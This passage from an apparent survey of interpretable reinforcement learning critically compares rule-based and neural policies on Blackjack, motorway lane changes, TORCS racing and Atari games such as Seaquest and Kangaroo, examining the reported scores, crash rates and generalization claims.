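Each set of rules matches or beats the DQN in its own paper. But the DQN that BASIL beat scores over 20 points higher than both kinds of weighted rules. The gap is larger on CartPole, where DQN scores 161 in the rule actor's paper and the maximum of 500 in BASIL's. Whether rules match networks can therefore depend on which DQN a researcher trains.

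The weighted rules also perform worse than BASIL's list, which amounts to a single rule. A short, effective rule policy for Mountain Car therefore exists, and both of the other methods could easily express it with threshold tests on single features, but their training failed to find it. This is probably because rule-based Q-learning has to estimate how many steps remain from every position and speed, which is much harder than choosing a direction. The rule actor avoids this difficulty and does somewhat better, but it still depends on random exploration to reach the flag for the first time.

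### Can a person read a sum of ten rules?

Yang, Le Bodic and colleagues call additive rules "modular" and "simulatable" because a person can read one rule at a time and work out its contribution mentally. That seems fair for prediction, where a reader who sees that a rule adds 500 to the estimated price of a car has learned something about the price. But a policy chooses an action by comparing totals, so the reader can't tell how a rule for one action affects the choice without also working out the totals for the others.

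In the Blackjack hand above, one rule subtracts 0.538 from sticking. Yang and colleagues interpret it as a reason to avoid sticking, but the agent sticks. The rule reflects that a strong dealer card makes sticking less profitable, but it doesn't account for hitting, which is even worse on a 20. An engineer changing this weight would also have to check the 26 combinations of player total and dealer card that the rule covers.

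The 19 printed rules contain 59 conditions between them. Blackjack's well-known basic strategy covers the same hands, without a usable ace, in four lines:

```
1. with 17 or more:                           stick
2. with 13 to 16, if the dealer shows 2 to 6: stick
3. with 12, if the dealer shows 4 to 6:       stick
4. otherwise:                                 hit
```

This list gives only the decision, while the weighted rules also estimate how good each choice is, so a reader can see which decisions are close. Sticking on 20 beats hitting by at least 0.27, for example, so a small error in one weight wouldn't change that decision. A person can also check any single decision by the weighted rules exactly, with a few minutes of addition, which nobody could do for a large network.

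*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) found that no class of policy offers the best balance of readability and performance on every task. Weighted rules are easiest to follow when few of them overlap or when the state has only two features. For Blackjack and Mountain Car, Yang and colleagues colour a map of all the states by each action's total weight, which shows where one action overtakes another. A building with five heating zones has too many measurements for such a map, so the reader would have to add up the weights for each state.

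## Driving: rules for lane changes and speed

Unlike mazes and card games, driving has no short list of actions, because a car's wheel and pedals can take any position within a range. Rules that end in named actions therefore need a discrete version of the task. Researchers usually let the agent pick a manoeuvre, such as "change left" or "keep lane", while a separate controller handles the steering and acceleration.

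In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) divide driving into three levels. Navigation plans the route, guidance picks manoeuvres along it, and stabilization turns each manoeuvre into movements of the car. Their deep agent learns only guidance, and they assume that a mechanism for carrying out its decisions already exists.

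The driving simulator highway-env can be used with discrete or continuous actions. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent has five actions: change to the left lane, change to the right lane, accelerate, brake or do nothing. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) uses the same simulator, but each action is a pair of real numbers for acceleration and steering.

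A policy for manoeuvres can be short partly because it leaves out much of the driving. "Change left" doesn't specify how sharply the car turns, or what it does if the gap closes halfway across. The controller handles these details, so it largely determines ride comfort and contributes to some crashes.

### Ten rules for a motorway

Sharifi and Fallah (2023), in *Symbolic Imitation Learning*, built a rule policy with three lane actions: keep lane, change left and change right. They divide the area around the car into eight sectors:

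```
front-left  | front | front-right
left        |  CAR  | right
back-left   | back  | back-right
```

The predicates indicate whether each sector is occupied, whether the vehicle in it is faster or slower than the agent, whether there is a lane on either side, and whether the gaps ahead and behind are safe.

The rules come from Popper, a program for inductive logic programming, the learning of logical rules from examples. For each rule, Popper receives situations where its conclusion is true and others where it is false. Popper proposes a candidate rule and tests it on these examples. If the candidate fails, Popper also discards related candidates that would fail for the same reason.

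In plain words, the lane rules are as follows, with mirror images on the left for the first two:

```
never change right:    car on the right
                       OR no lane on the right
avoid changing right:  faster car behind on the right
                       OR slower car ahead on the right
avoid keeping lane:    faster car too close behind
prefer left:           car ahead AND left free
                       AND front-left free
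prefer right:          car ahead AND left occupied
                       AND front-left occupied
                       AND right free AND front-right free
```

The agent removes the "never" actions, then the "avoid" actions, and uses the preferences to choose among the rest. If nothing is left, it can take an action it would normally avoid. Keeping the lane is not on the "never" list, so at least one action always remains. The two preferences can't conflict, because one requires the left sector to be free and the other requires it to be occupied. Sharifi and Fallah also add rules by hand to connect the learned ones.

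The rules lead to some odd behaviour. Suppose the agent is behind a slow lorry, with a car directly on its left, nobody in front of that car, and an empty right lane. Neither preference applies, so unless a supplementary rule covers the case, the agent stays behind the lorry. The last rule also lets the agent overtake on the right, which German law mostly forbids on the kind of motorway used in the tests.

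### What Popper learned from

Sharifi and Fallah labelled the examples using their own knowledge of driving. The method therefore imitates human judgements instead of learning from reward, so it isn't reinforcement learning.

Nearly every rule has exactly 1,024 examples, which is the number of ways to set ten true-or-false statements, here eight sectors and two lane checks. The counts of positive examples also suggest that the examples cover every combination. "Never change right" should be true in three-quarters of the combinations, or 768, and "prefer right" fixes five of the ten statements, which leaves 32. Both match the reported numbers. The labels appear to follow the same rules that Popper then found. Popper's perfect accuracy on all ten rules shows that it can recover a rule from a complete table of answers, but is little evidence that it can discover how people drive.

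The journal version, *Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025), tests what happens when some labels are wrong. For "prefer right", recall, the share of positive examples that the learned rule covers, fell to 0.62 when 2 percent of the labels were flipped and to 0.12 at 20 percent. Popper probably still found the right rule and scored lower because some of the labels used to measure recall were wrong, although the paper concludes that the method is brittle. Flipping 2 percent of 1,024 labels leaves about 31 of the 32 correct positives and adds about 19 wrong ones. A perfect rule covers only the 31, so its recall against these labels is 31/50, or 0.62. The same calculation gives 0.12 at 20 percent. Most of the other rules fit this pattern, although the rule for avoiding a right change did get worse.

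### Speed rules that leave the smoothness to a controller

The remaining three rules choose a mode for the car's speed:

```
catch up:  no car ahead
follow:    car ahead AND gap safe
brake:     slower car ahead AND gap not safe
```

Popper can't learn formulas with real numbers, so the researchers wrote those by hand. With *v* for the agent's speed, *u* for the speed of the car ahead and *D* for the gap, the accelerations are:

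```
catch up:  (desired speed − v) / 0.04
follow:    (u² − v²) / (2·(D − 15))
brake:     −v² / (2·D)
```

The first formula would bring the car to its desired speed within one time step of 0.04 seconds. To go from 100 to 110 km/h, it gives an acceleration of about 69 m/s², seven times that of gravity. At 110 km/h with a gap of 10 metres, the last formula gives braking of 47 m/s², but ordinary tyres allow only about 10. A controller turns these values into gradual changes of speed, so an engineer could not tell from the three rules alone how smoothly the car drives or whether it could stop in time.

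### Crashes and speed against imitating networks

Sharifi and Fallah tested the rules in highD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. They inserted a simulated car into the recorded traffic and had it drive 2,100 metres per trip. The baseline was a network trained on more than 160,000 recorded states to imitate the lane choices of the drivers. Hand-written rules controlled its speed. Each agent made 50 trips in each direction, and the network had trained only on traffic going from left to right:

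| | Network, left to right | Rules, left to right | Network, right to left | Rules, right to left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 6 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Lane changes | 3 | 40 | 4 | 38 |
| Average speed (km/h) | 110.2 | 116.6 | 109.2 | 116.4 |

The rules did better on both safety and speed, but they also had more information. The network received the positions of the eight surrounding vehicles and its own speed. The rules could also use the other vehicles' speeds, which matter a lot when a fast car approaches from behind. The network hardly ever changed lanes, perhaps because recorded drivers keep their lane most of the time and a network can imitate them fairly accurately by always staying in its lane.

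A true crash rate of up to about 6 percent could also produce no crashes in 50 trips. The 2025 version of *Symbolic Imitation Learning* used 100 trips with at least five random seeds. The rules completed 100 percent of trips without a crash in one direction and 98 percent in the other. The 98 percent result amounts to about one crash every 105 kilometres, far too many for a real car. On NGSim, a set of recordings from a congested American highway, the rules completed 96 percent of trips without a crash after the researchers removed some of the traffic.

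Some of these crashes weren't the agent's fault. The other vehicles follow recorded paths and can't react to the agent's car, so they sometimes hit it from behind. The crash rates are therefore a poor guide to how either rules or networks would perform in real traffic.

The 2025 version also adds two stronger imitation methods. One predicts a range of plausible actions and averaged 99.9 km/h. The other, GAIL, trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its actions from a driver's. GAIL averaged 115.1 km/h, almost as fast as the rules at 116.1 km/h, but crashed often. The rules' average is above their desired speed of 110 km/h, possibly because the "follow" rule matches the speed of the car ahead even when that car is faster.

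### A logic filter around a DQN

*Towards Safe Autonomous Driving Policies using a Neuro-Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (Sharifi, Yildirim and Fallah, 2023), from the same laboratory, uses a Prolog program to list the safe lane actions in each state and a DQN to choose among them. The reward favours speed and subtracts 5 for each lane change and up to 100 for crashing or leaving the road.

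With the filter, the agent had no crashes during training, and its return levelled off after about 500 episodes, compared with 970 for a plain DQN. The researchers then tested both agents on 50 trips in each direction:

| Direction | Agent | Crashes | Left the road | Lane changes | Time steps per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | Plain DQN | 14 | 0 | 204 | 657 |
| Left to right | DQN with logic | 2 | 0 | 43 | 592 |
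| Right to left | Plain DQN | 5 | 33 | 115 | 684 |
| Right to left | DQN with logic | 3 | 0 | 38 | 603 |

It is unclear whether the filter was on during the test that produced these numbers. Sharifi and colleagues write that they switched it off to make the comparison fair, which would mean that an ordinary network was driving and the rules had only helped to train it. But their summary credits the better test results to removing dangerous actions while the trained agent drives, which would require the filter to be on. The 33 to 0 result also suggests that it was on. An agent trained behind the filter never left the road during training, so only the small penalty for any lane change could have taught it not to.

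The change of direction also favours the rules, because the Prolog program has a separate case for each direction of travel. The network's input appears to include the lane number, and the lanes are numbered 1 to 3 in one direction and 4 to 6 in the other. A network trained on one side would therefore receive lane numbers on the other side that it had not seen in training. Numbering the lanes from the driver's right might have removed much of this problem. The group later published a journal version, *Toward Safe Autonomous Highway Driving Policies using a Neuro-Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sharifi, Yildirim and Fallah, 2026).

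There is only weak evidence that discrete rules can drive as well as a deep agent. The crash rates above come from one laboratory, in traffic that can't react. The imitating network had less information than the rules, and the plain DQN crashed in 28 percent of trips even in its training direction. Baugh and colleagues proposed highway-env as a test for their logic rules in 2023, but their later experiments with policies didn't include it.

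Recent work in the standard simulators adds little. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* produces decision trees in highway-env, but they explain a safety filter that keeps the agent 20 metres from other vehicles, and they don't choose the manoeuvres. *A Hybrid Input based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Change Decision-Making* (Gao, Qu and Chen, 2025) uses a deep agent for lane changes in CARLA, a more realistic simulator, with separate vehicle control. Comparing crash rates across set-ups doesn't help either, because they depend so much on the traffic. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, which raised the speed limit and added vehicles, even the best of three methods failed in 34 percent of highway runs.

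### Trees that steer the car themselves

Another option is to let the rules output numbers. Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, developed ICCT, the tree that did well in the continuous version of Lunar Lander. Each of its leaves computes

action = Σ_j (β_j·x_j − φ_j)

where the sum covers only a few chosen features *x*, and training sets β and φ. A leaf might set the acceleration to 0.1 times the gap minus 2, for example. A gap of 25 metres then gives 0.5 and a gap of 30 gives 1.0, so the response changes gradually. The action can still jump when the car crosses from one leaf to another, but the reader can see where this happens.

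Paleja and colleagues trained these trees by reinforcement learning on six tasks, four of which involved driving. In those four, the trees matched the baselines or beat them by up to 33 percent, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the deep networks. The researchers also built simulations from the lane layouts of two American highways, I-94 in Michigan and I-280 in California, and report that the trained trees drove safely in them and followed traffic regulations.

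These results are more favourable to readable policies than any in the discrete case, and the trees learned from reward. They don't show that a list of if-then rules would do as well, because part of the trees' performance comes from the formulas in their leaves.

### Do readable policies cope better with new roads?

The idea that readable policies generalize better became prominent through a car-racing simulator called TORCS. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to drive and then searched for short programs that imitated it. One program for acceleration amounts to this:

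```
if within 0.001 of the track's centre line:
    target = 0.44
otherwise:
    target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − engine speed)
             + 0.01 × (sum of recent differences)
             + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − latest)
```

The programs were slower than the network. They took 62 seconds to lap the easier track, compared with the network's 54, and 2:39 to lap the harder one, Aalborg, compared with 1:50. But they steered much more smoothly and finished all four tracks they hadn't trained on, while the network crashed on every one.

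Most of the driving skill was in the formula, and the if-then part added little speed. A program with no conditions was 0.04 seconds slower per lap on the easier track and about 6 seconds slower on Aalborg. A follow-up, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), extended the experiments to 25 random seeds and also tested programs on tracks they had not trained on.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs coped with new tracks because they drove slowly. The network's reward at each step was

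β·V·cos θ − |V·sin θ| − V·|d|

where V is the speed, θ the angle between the car and the track, and *d* the distance from the centre line. The original experiments set β to 1. Suppose the car is at an angle of 10 degrees and *d* is 0.3. Each extra unit of speed then adds 0.51 to the reward. With β at 0.5, it adds only 0.02, so there is almost nothing to gain from going faster until the car is straight and central.

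Rajabpour and colleagues trained new networks with β at 0.5 and kept the 29 sensor inputs. The table gives lap times, with the share of successful networks in brackets:

| Track | Program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
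| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

The cautious networks could handle new tracks, and those trained on Aalborg were faster than the program on all three harder tracks. But the percentages include only networks that learned to finish their training track, which were 13 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg. The re-test shows that a network can generalize in TORCS, but not that training reliably produces one that does.

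The test with matching inputs uses Karel, a grid world with discrete actions such as "move" and "turn left". Karel programs can check only the nearby cells and whether there is a marker to pick up. In the original comparison, a network that saw the whole grid failed completely when the grid grew to 100 by 100 cells. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the programs' local view, plus the network's own last action. It scored perfectly on the large grid in four of five tasks, while the programs did so in two. A more complex network with memory had mostly failed with the local view, so matching the inputs wasn't enough by itself.

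Rajabpour and colleagues also propose a maze with wide corridors, where following a wall doesn't work. A language model wrote a program that solved it at any size, and PPO failed. But the program's input included the full map and the position of the goal, while the network's input covered only nearby cells. They criticize earlier work for the same mismatch.

Their parking task is closer to driving with manoeuvres. The agent has to leave a space between two parked cars, and the test uses tighter spaces than training does. The rule policy is a set of modes with conditions for switching between them, such as "go forward and left until the car ahead is within 0.30, then reverse to the right". Rajabpour and colleagues compared it with a DQN that chose from a fixed list of actions:

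| | Rule policy | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Success in training spaces | 26% | 86% |
| Success in tighter spaces | 16% | 18% |
| Runs that solved every training case | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Runs that solved every test case | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

The DQN did much better than the rule policies in training and about as well in the tighter spaces. But both rule policies that solved every training case also solved every test case, while none of the six DQNs that solved every training case did. An engineer who can train many policies and keep the best would therefore do better with rules here, although two successes are weak evidence.

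## Atari games: rules over objects, and mixtures of rules and networks

A driving simulator can give the agent a list of nearby vehicles, which makes it easy to check whether there is a car ahead, but an Atari game provides only a picture. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks, picks up divers and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. "If oxygen is low, go up" is an obvious rule, but none of the pixel values is labelled "oxygen". Before anyone can write or learn such a rule, someone has to extract objects from the picture and define predicates over them, such as "oxygen is low".

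Most researchers skip the first step. OCAtari, a library that several of the methods below use, reads the positions of objects directly from the game's memory. For the second step, a small function gives each predicate a truth value between 0 and 1. If *x* is the oxygen level, from 0 to 100, "oxygen low" could be σ((20 − x)/5), where σ is the logistic function. Its value is about 0.88 at a level of 10 and 0.02 at a level of 40.

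Objects also call for a richer kind of rule. The predicates in earlier sections were complete statements, such as "door ahead". In first-order logic, a predicate can take objects as arguments, as in "left of (player, ladder)", and a rule can refer to "some ladder" without naming one. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs past monkeys to reach her child, three rules cover any number of ladders:

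```
up:    on some ladder AND that ladder is on this floor
right: left of some ladder AND that ladder is on this floor
left:  right of some ladder AND that ladder is on this floor
```

If the kangaroo stands between two ladders, "left" and "right" are both true, so these rules need a way to settle conflicts. All the methods in this section use weights, probabilities or an order of priority.

### Using a network to narrow the search for rules

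Early methods for learning first-order policies considered too many candidate rules. Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning, which Jiang and Luo introduced in 2019, built every rule that fitted a template and learned their weights by gradient descent. The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of actions, objects and relations, so the method could handle only simple, abstract tasks. It also invented predicates without a stated meaning, as neural DNF-MT later did in Door Corridor. In 2021, Kimura and colleagues built policies from networks whose units are soft logical operators. GALOIS, which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2022, learned to fill in the blanks in a partly written logic program.

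Delfosse, Shindo and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, used a trained network to reduce the number of candidate rules. Their method, NUDGE, starts with a very general rule, such as "jump if there is an enemy", and adds one condition at a time. It scores each candidate by how closely its action probabilities match the network's, summed over many recorded states. It then divides that sum by how often the rule's conditions hold, because a vague rule whose conditions almost always hold would otherwise score well. NUDGE keeps the best candidates for the next round. An actor-critic method then adjusts the weights of the selected rules, with the rules as the actor and a network as the critic.

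In GetOut, the agent has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding an enemy. NUDGE found these rules:

```
0.57  jump:   enemy close by
0.29  right:  key to the right AND NOT holding the key
0.56  right:  door to the right AND holding the key
0.32  left:   key to the left AND NOT holding the key
0.30  left:   door to the left AND holding the key
```

Delfosse and colleagues tested the search on GetOut and two other small games that they adapted. In 3Fishes, the agent eats a smaller fish and avoids a bigger one, and in Loot it collects keys and opens chests. NUDGE scored higher than a PPO network in 3Fishes, varied less between runs in GetOut and learned faster in Loot, where it needed 800,000 steps and PPO needed 5 million. When the researchers set all the weights to 1, the return fell from 17.9 to 11.6 in GetOut and from 5.7 to 0.5 in Loot. A reader who ignores the weights would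 therefore misjudge what the agent does.

The Atari results are much weaker evidence. In Asterix, NUDGE scored 6,259 and DQN scored 124.5, but the DQN score is useless as a baseline because random play scored 235. In Freeway, NUDGE scored 21.4 and DQN scored 25.8. In both games, an expert supplied the rules and training only set their weights.

Even in a small game, a rule's name may not match what the rule does. The appendix of *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* lists the rules for 3Fishes. The rule "down to dodge" applies when there is a bigger fish on the left, and "up to eat" has exactly the same conditions but a higher weight. The researchers chose the names of the actions, so "to eat" describes what they intended the rule to do, even though the player can't eat a bigger fish.

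### Leaving the dangerous moments to a network

Rules such as "go to the ladder" are easy to write, but it is hard to specify exactly where to stand to punch a monkey. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, therefore run a rule policy and a network side by side. The network sees the screen and the rules see the objects. The agent samples its action from a mixture of the two:

π = β · π_network + (1 − β) · π_rules

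The weight β, between 0 and 1, comes from a second set of rules. In Kangaroo, these give more weight to the network if a monkey or a coconut is close, and to the action rules if nothing is near. Suppose β is 0.8 beside a monkey. If the network gives punching a probability of 0.7 and the action rules give it 0.1, the agent punches with probability 0.58.

To find the rules' action probabilities, BlendRL first multiplies the truth values of each rule's conditions. In one example, "same floor" is 0.9 and "on ladder" is 0.3, so going up scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The condition for going right is 0.8, so going right scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If these were the only two actions, a softmax would give them probabilities of about 0.39 and 0.61. PPO trains the network, the weights of both sets of rules and a critic together. An added entropy term discourages β from settling at 0 or 1, so the agent keeps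 using both policies.

A language model, GPT-4o, wrote the rules and the predicates from a description of each game. The researchers deliberately left out that the player can punch monkeys, shoot sharks or jump over barrels, so the network had to discover these skills. The average scores were:

| Game | Human | DQN | PPO | NUDGE | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 2,739 | 2,696 | 790 | 3,058 | 12,619 |
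| Seaquest | 4,425 | 2,794 | 837 | 64 | 4,204 |
| Donkey Kong | 7,320 | 253 | 2,080 | 122 | 3,541 |

The large lead in Kangaroo is hard to interpret. Shindo and colleagues removed the falling coconuts, repeated the first stage and randomized the starting position. In Donkey Kong, they only repeated the first stage and randomized the starting position. The DQN scores for Kangaroo and Seaquest have no margins of error, so they probably come from earlier work on the original games. NUDGE's 64 points in Seaquest are unsurprising because it was given the same rules as BlendRL, which don't cover shooting, and had no network to make up for the omission.

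Seaquest, the only unmodified game, gives the best evidence. BlendRL scored about five times as much as PPO on it and nearly reached the human score. PPO had learned to shoot sharks but never refilled its oxygen. A network that exploits one source of points this way is a weak baseline, and Shindo and colleagues did not train a stronger one. In 2020, Badia and colleagues had already presented Agent57, a deep agent that outperformed the human benchmark on Atari.

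In Seaquest, the action rules changed little during training, and all six ended up with weights between 0.21 and 0.24. The weights of the rules for β differ much more. "Use the network if an enemy is close" has a weight of 0.98, while "use the rules if oxygen is low" has only 0.02. Low oxygen by itself therefore hardly shifts control towards the rule for surfacing. Readers can see this in the list of rules only if they look at the weights as well as the conditions.

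Replacing the second set of rules with a network made the agent harder to interpret and lowered its score from 186 to 92 in Kangaroo and from 40 to 18 in Seaquest. These scores are on a different scale from the returns above.

### Learning what "left of" means

The rules above depend on functions that define "left of" and "close by", and a definition that works in one game can fail in another. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder matters only on the same floor, while in Seaquest a diver can be to the player's left at any depth. In Skiing, the player races downhill and has to start steering before reaching the flags.

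Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, replace these functions with small networks that learn from play. Each one takes the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects, as fractions of the screen, and returns a truth value. Reward alone can't ensure that the result means what its name suggests, because an agent could learn "left" and "right" the wrong way round. GRAIL therefore starts from a generic definition that a language model has written as a short program. During training, it compares the two definitions on a grid of 49 by 49 positions and adds their disagreement to BlendRL's loss:

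total loss = BlendRL loss + (1 − γ·t/T) · c · disagreement

*t* is the current training step and *T* is the total number of steps. With *c* at 0.3 and γ at 1, the weight on the disagreement is 0.3 at the start, 0.15 halfway through and 0 at the end. The language model's definition therefore guides early learning but doesn't determine the final meaning.

The predicates and the rules that use them would be difficult to learn at once, since an agent can't tell whether a rule is useful without knowing what its conditions mean. Shindo and colleagues first removed all enemies, switched off BlendRL's main network and kept the rule weights fixed. The average returns in this first stage were:

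| Source of the predicates' meaning | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Functions from BlendRL | 3,683 | 983 |
| GPT-4o's definitions, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude's definitions, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL, starting from GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL, starting from Claude | 3,625 | 981 |
| No predicates (PPO network) | 1,045 | 453 |

In Kangaroo, the agent needed both the language model's initial definition and learning from reward. In Seaquest, it learned about equally well from reward alone, so the language model contributed little to the score. In Skiing, learning improved the score with Claude's definitions from −5,388 to −5,021, but did not improve it with GPT-4o's, which scored −5,171 before learning and −5,253 after.

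For the second stage, the researchers brought back the enemies, froze the predicates and trained the main network and the mixture. The scores were a misleading measure of what the agents achieved. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude had the highest return, 8,155, but reached the child only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 for BlendRL. In Seaquest, BlendRL had the highest return, 4,706, but never completed a rescue of six divers, while GRAIL with GPT-4o completed 1.05 per episode.

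A faulty predicate may explain BlendRL's behaviour in Seaquest. The BlendRL paper's printed function for "close by" applies σ to the distance, so its value rises as the enemy gets farther away. If distances are in pixels, the value would be close to 1 almost everywhere. The published code may be only a sketch, but GRAIL's heat maps show that BlendRL's version of "enemy close by" has nearly the same value across the whole screen. The rule "use the network if an enemy is close" would then mean in practice "use the network if an enemy is visible", and the rules about divers would rarely be used.

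GRAIL's own predicates can also be wrong. In some Kangaroo runs, "left of the ladder" became true on a different floor from the ladder. "On the ladder" became biased towards the top floor, probably because reaching the top earns so much reward. Shindo and colleagues found such errors mostly when *c* was too low. They could detect the errors only by drawing a map of each predicate, because the rules look the same whether "left of" is right or wrong.

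GRAIL still needs a list of predicates, a set of rules and the objects' positions. A different method with the same name, presented in *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), trains a network to estimate the probability that each predicate is true from the image, using OCAtari only for the correct answers during training. A second network predicts where a human player would look. If 30 percent of the predicted gaze falls on the player and 50 percent on an enemy, the predicate "player close to enemy" gets a gaze score of 1 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.65. The method multiplies the predicate's probability by this score, so objects that people ignore have less influence on the rules. It learns the rules' weights by imitating recorded human play, but an expert still supplies the rules.

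### NEXUS: rules choose the skill, networks carry it out

Each of BlendRL's action rules still selects a single joystick move. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, argue that this makes readable policies impossible in complicated games, because the rules have to cover every small adjustment. They show a NUDGE policy for Seaquest with 16 rules and 46 conditions. To shoot left, it checks that an enemy is visible, on the left and at the same depth, and that the submarine is facing left.

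They also print a long decision tree for Pong from SCoBots, another object-based method. At least four of its tests lead to the same action whether the answer is yes or no, so pruning would shorten the tree without changing what the agent does. The Seaquest rules support the argument better because they have no such obvious waste.

Emunds and colleagues propose NEXUS, in which rules choose among a few skills, such as "fight", "rescue divers" and "surface". A separate network carries out each skill, so only the choice of skill is readable. The Ms. Pac-Man agent of Szita and Lőrincz had a similar structure, with rules that switched modules on and off, but people wrote its modules by hand.

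Each skill has its own reward. The rescue skill is rewarded for each diver picked up, and the surfacing skill for refilling the oxygen. Every skill learns from everything the agent does, so the rescue skill can learn from a diver picked up by accident during a fight. The networks are trained with PQN, a simplified version of DQN that plays many copies of a game at once and doesn't store past moves. At every time step, a "meta-policy" decides which skill is active, and Emunds and colleagues compare three ways of making this decision.

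In the neural variant, another network estimates the game score each skill will lead to, and the agent uses the skill with the highest estimate. A person can see which skill the agent is using but not why it chose that skill.

The symbolic variant uses fixed rules. For Seaquest they are:

```
1. if oxygen low or all divers on board:  surface
2. if enemy close by:                     fight
3. if diver available:                    rescue
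4. otherwise:                             fight
```

Emunds and colleagues require that the conditions for different rules never overlap, so that exactly one rule accounts for each choice. The printed program achieves this through the order of its lines, since each line applies only when the earlier ones do not. The full condition for the third line therefore has four parts: enough oxygen, room for more divers, no enemy close by and a diver available.

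In the neuro-symbolic variant, the conditions can overlap, and they only determine which skills are allowed:

```
fight:    always
rescue:   if diver available
surface:  if oxygen low or all divers on board
```

A network then chooses the allowed skill with the highest estimated score. If fighting has an estimate of 4.1, rescuing 4.6 and surfacing 5.0, but surfacing isn't allowed, the agent rescues a diver. This avoids a fixed order of priorities, which can be wrong when a diver is very close and a shark only fairly close. But it also weakens the rules' guarantees, because they allow the agent to surface when oxygen is low but don't force it to. In the recorded games, it chose to surface in about 70 percent of the steps where the rules allowed it.

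GPT-4o suggested first versions of the rules and most of the rewards, based on the game's manual and a list of the available objects. Emunds and colleagues changed a good deal of this. For fighting in Seaquest, GPT-4o had proposed a reward whenever the number of enemies fell, which an agent might earn by waiting for a shark to leave the screen. The researchers instead rewarded an increase in score and penalized losing a life. They also set distances and oxygen levels, reordered priorities and wrote the overlapping rules themselves.

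### Results with and without enemies

PPO and PQN received the same lists of objects as NEXUS, so the comparison is fairer than one between objects and pixels. Emunds and colleagues trained each agent with six seeds. They measured game scores and also progress towards the goal in the manual, because agents often collect points without pursuing it. In an easier version of each game, which the agents had not trained on, the researchers removed all threats. For Seaquest, the averages were:

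| Agent | Score | Divers | Score, no enemies | Divers, no enemies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 0 | 4.7 |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.0 |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 | 9.2 | 0 | 6.7 |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 2,229 | 12.4 | 9,417 | 41.0 |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 2,186 | 10.8 | 2,483 | 15.3 |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 113 | 7.3 |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 24,756 | 55.6 |

For Kangaroo, the second measure is the percentage of the climb the agent completed. Values above 100 percent presumably mean it continued into the next level.

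| Agent | Score | Climb | Score, no threats | Climb, no threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 550 | 33% | 150 | 33% |
| PQN | 950 | 47% | 339 | 41% |
| NEXUS, neural | 1,889 | 71% | 551 | 59% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 1,030 | 84% | 449 | 52% |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 909 | 86% | 675 | 72% |
| NUDGE | 1,522 | 110% | 1,967 | 102% |
| BlendRL | 1,956 | 102% | 1,944 | 118% |

In the standard version of Seaquest, the symbolic variant clearly beats both deep baselines. In standard Kangaroo, it scores about the same as PQN but climbs much farther. NEXUS gets extra information from the skill rewards, so Emunds and colleagues also trained PQN with the same rewards, combined in three different ways. All three versions did much worse than NEXUS, mostly because they learned one skill and neglected the others. Dividing the game into skills therefore seems to help by itself.

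The deep baselines are still not very strong. Shindo and colleagues list DQN scores of 2,794 in Seaquest and 2,696 in Kangaroo, higher than any NEXUS variant's. Emunds and colleagues use JAXAtari, a reimplementation of the games, so the scores are only roughly comparable. BlendRL's scores also differ between papers. In Seaquest it scores 4,204 in one and 2,139 in the other, and in Kangaroo its score falls from 12,619 in the modified game to 1,956 in the standard one.

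Removing the enemies makes both games easier for people, but the deep agents' scores in Seaquest fall to zero because they earn their points by shooting enemies. PPO and PQN still pick up four or five divers, apparently without completing a rescue. Deep agents take a similar shortcut in Pong, where they tend to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. As with the wall-following agent in DistShift, scores in the unmodified game don't reveal the shortcut.

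The symbolic variant collects over three times as many divers when the enemies are gone, because "enemy close by" is never true and the third rule applies whenever a diver is available. The neuro-symbolic variant improves much less. Its rules always allow fighting, and its scores were learned in a game where fighting earned high rewards, so it may keep choosing to fight. The strict rules work better here because they don't let the network influence that choice.

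In Kangaroo, removing the threats reduces the symbolic agent's climb from 84 to 52 percent despite its rules, while the neuro-symbolic variant's falls from 86 to 72 percent. The rules can correctly select the navigation skill even when the network that carries it out performs badly.

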